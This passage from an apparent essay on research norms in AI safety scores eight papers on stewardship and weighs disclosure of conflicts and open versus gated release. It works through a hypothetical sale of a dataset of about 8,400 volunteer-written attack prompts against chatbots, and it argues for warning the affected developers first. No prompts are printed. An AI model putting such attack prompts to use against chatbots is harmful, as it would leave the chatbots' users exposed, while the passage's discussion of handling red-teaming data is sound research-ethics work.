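| Red-teaming and safety tests | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding models' internals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance to attacks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average stewardship score for all eight papers was low:

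(4 × 0.50 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.38 out of 2

Navaie chose the papers as illustrations, so the average is weak evidence about the whole field. One person did most of the scoring, and a second, who scored three of the papers, gave the same mark in 83% of cases. In the discussion, Navaie describes independent checks as near zero in every area, but three of the four areas received partial scores for them. Under the scoring rules, a 1 for independent checks means that researchers checked their own work thoroughly but nobody outside did.

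Stewardship is hard to sustain because it continues after the grant has run out and the students have left. A steward also can't recall copies that others already have, just as Meta couldn't recall LLaMA. But many users want to know about errors and will switch to a corrected version. Epoch AI could correct or remove FrontierMath's faulty problems in 2026 because it was still maintaining the benchmark.

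The company in the example might offer to maintain the public version itself, and it has more money for this than the university. But it would also have a commercial reason to neglect that version. It would be better for the university to remain the steward and for the company to pay a yearly maintenance fee as part of the price.

### Disclose who profits

Anyone who proposes or approves a change of use should disclose who stands to profit from it, including themselves. Under this norm, OpenAI would publish a rule on when Zico Kolter must recuse himself from its safety committee's discussions of Gray Swan's work, and would record each recusal.

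Navaie also proposes that researchers disclose any access to models, data or computing power that outsiders trying to repeat the work would lack. This matters when an artifact becomes a product, because a buyer may be paying for a head start as much as for the data. All eight papers scored zero on the principle that covers funding and conflicts of interest, but that principle also covers negative results and corrections, so the zeros don't show that the researchers hid their funding.

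Disclosure has limits. Readers can't easily tell how much to discount an opinion from somebody with shares in the buyer, and that person may feel free to be less careful once the interest is public. The American biology policy bars people with conflicts of interest from the institution's review committee. That is harder in AI safety, where many of the people who understand an artifact have worked for, advised or invested in a company that might want it. A reasonable compromise is for everyone to disclose their interests and for those with a direct financial interest not to vote.

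Suppose the team's leader earns $20,000 a year advising the company, and the university keeps a third of any sale. The leader should still explain the data to the reviewers but leave the decision to others. The university should publish the buyer's name, the price and how it will divide the money. Some buyers will refuse to make the price public, so the university may lose a few deals.

### Open release or gated release

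Whoever judges a release needs a default for when there is little evidence, and safety researchers disagree about what it should be. Under Navaie's code, researchers publish unless a committee approves a written case for withholding something. Apollo Research instead starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower it must justify the change. Apollo also redacts sensitive information from what it publishes.

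Supporters of openness can point to mistakes that outsiders found because they had the data. Chehbouni and colleagues could audit HH-RLHF only because Anthropic had published it. Navaie argues that secrecy is a hazard in safety research, since errors persist when nobody else can look for them. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-teaming study of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The study also doesn't show that secrecy is the reason, because other researchers often have little incentive to check even public work.

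Restrictions can also fall mainly on honest people, as they did on the Stanford team behind Alpaca after LLaMA leaked.

Those who prefer gated release draw the opposite lesson from LLaMA, that nobody can undo a release. They can also cite Mythos, whose first users had two months to find and repair flaws before the public got a version of a similar model. Contractor and colleagues discuss an older case, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text. It published the full model that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests to supporters of openness that the fear was exaggerated, while supporters of staged release think the process worked as it should, since OpenAI used the delay to look for problems before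 releasing the full model.

The evidence for openness is easier to see than the evidence for gates, because an error found by an outsider is on record, while an attack prevented by a gate looks the same as a danger that never existed. This makes it easy to underrate gates, but it also lets a company credit its gate with preventing almost anything.

The value of delaying publication depends on what defenders can do with the extra time. If an attack works on a chatbot that its developer hosts, the developer can fix the weakness for every user at once, so a delay of a few months may prevent a lot of harm. If it works on an open-weight model, people will keep running old copies whatever the developer does, so a delay protects fewer people, and waiting until the attack stops working could mean never publishing it.

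Temporarily restricting access is the better default for the team's data, because the team can lift the restriction later but could never take back a public release. This argument holds only if the restriction is temporary, and a company that sells access has a reason to keep it in place. The team should therefore set the conditions for publication before it signs anything with the company.

### Where the norms conflict in the sale

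The company's demand for exclusive rights conflicts with most of the norms. It wants attack prompts that its competitors don't have, but the developers of the affected chatbots need the same prompts to protect their users, and the team's conditions for release would eventually make them public. If the team warns the developers first, many of the prompts will stop working and the price will fall. The team should warn them anyway, because otherwise it would be taking money to leave other people's chatbots unsafe for longer.

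Several smaller conflicts have no perfect solution:

- **Review and enforceable terms.** The company wants a contract it can rely on, but a later review might suspend its access. The contract can list the grounds for suspension and promise a partial refund, though the company will probably pay less for data it might lose.
- **Consent and stable versions.** If a volunteer withdraws after the sale, the steward can remove that person's prompts from future versions. Researchers then can't exactly repeat tests that used the old version. The team should explain this limit when it asks for consent.
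- **Disclosure and security.** Publishing the buyer's name tells thieves who holds thousands of working attacks. The university could delay the announcement until developers have fixed the worst weaknesses, but it should tell the volunteers and the foundation before the sale.
- **Expertise and independence.** The team understands the attacks best and has the most to gain. Outside reviewers will need its help, and may miss a danger that the team doesn't mention.

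When these interests conflict, chatbot users should come first, because they never agreed to any of the risk. The volunteers should come next, because they worked unpaid, relying on what the team told them. The company and the university should come last, because they can protect their own interests in the negotiations.

On these terms the company would get a non-exclusive licence to about 8,400 prompts, many of which would soon stop working. It might offer $100,000 instead of $400,000, or lose interest. The university would then have to find money for maintenance elsewhere, but the developers would still have the attacks they need to fix their chatbots.
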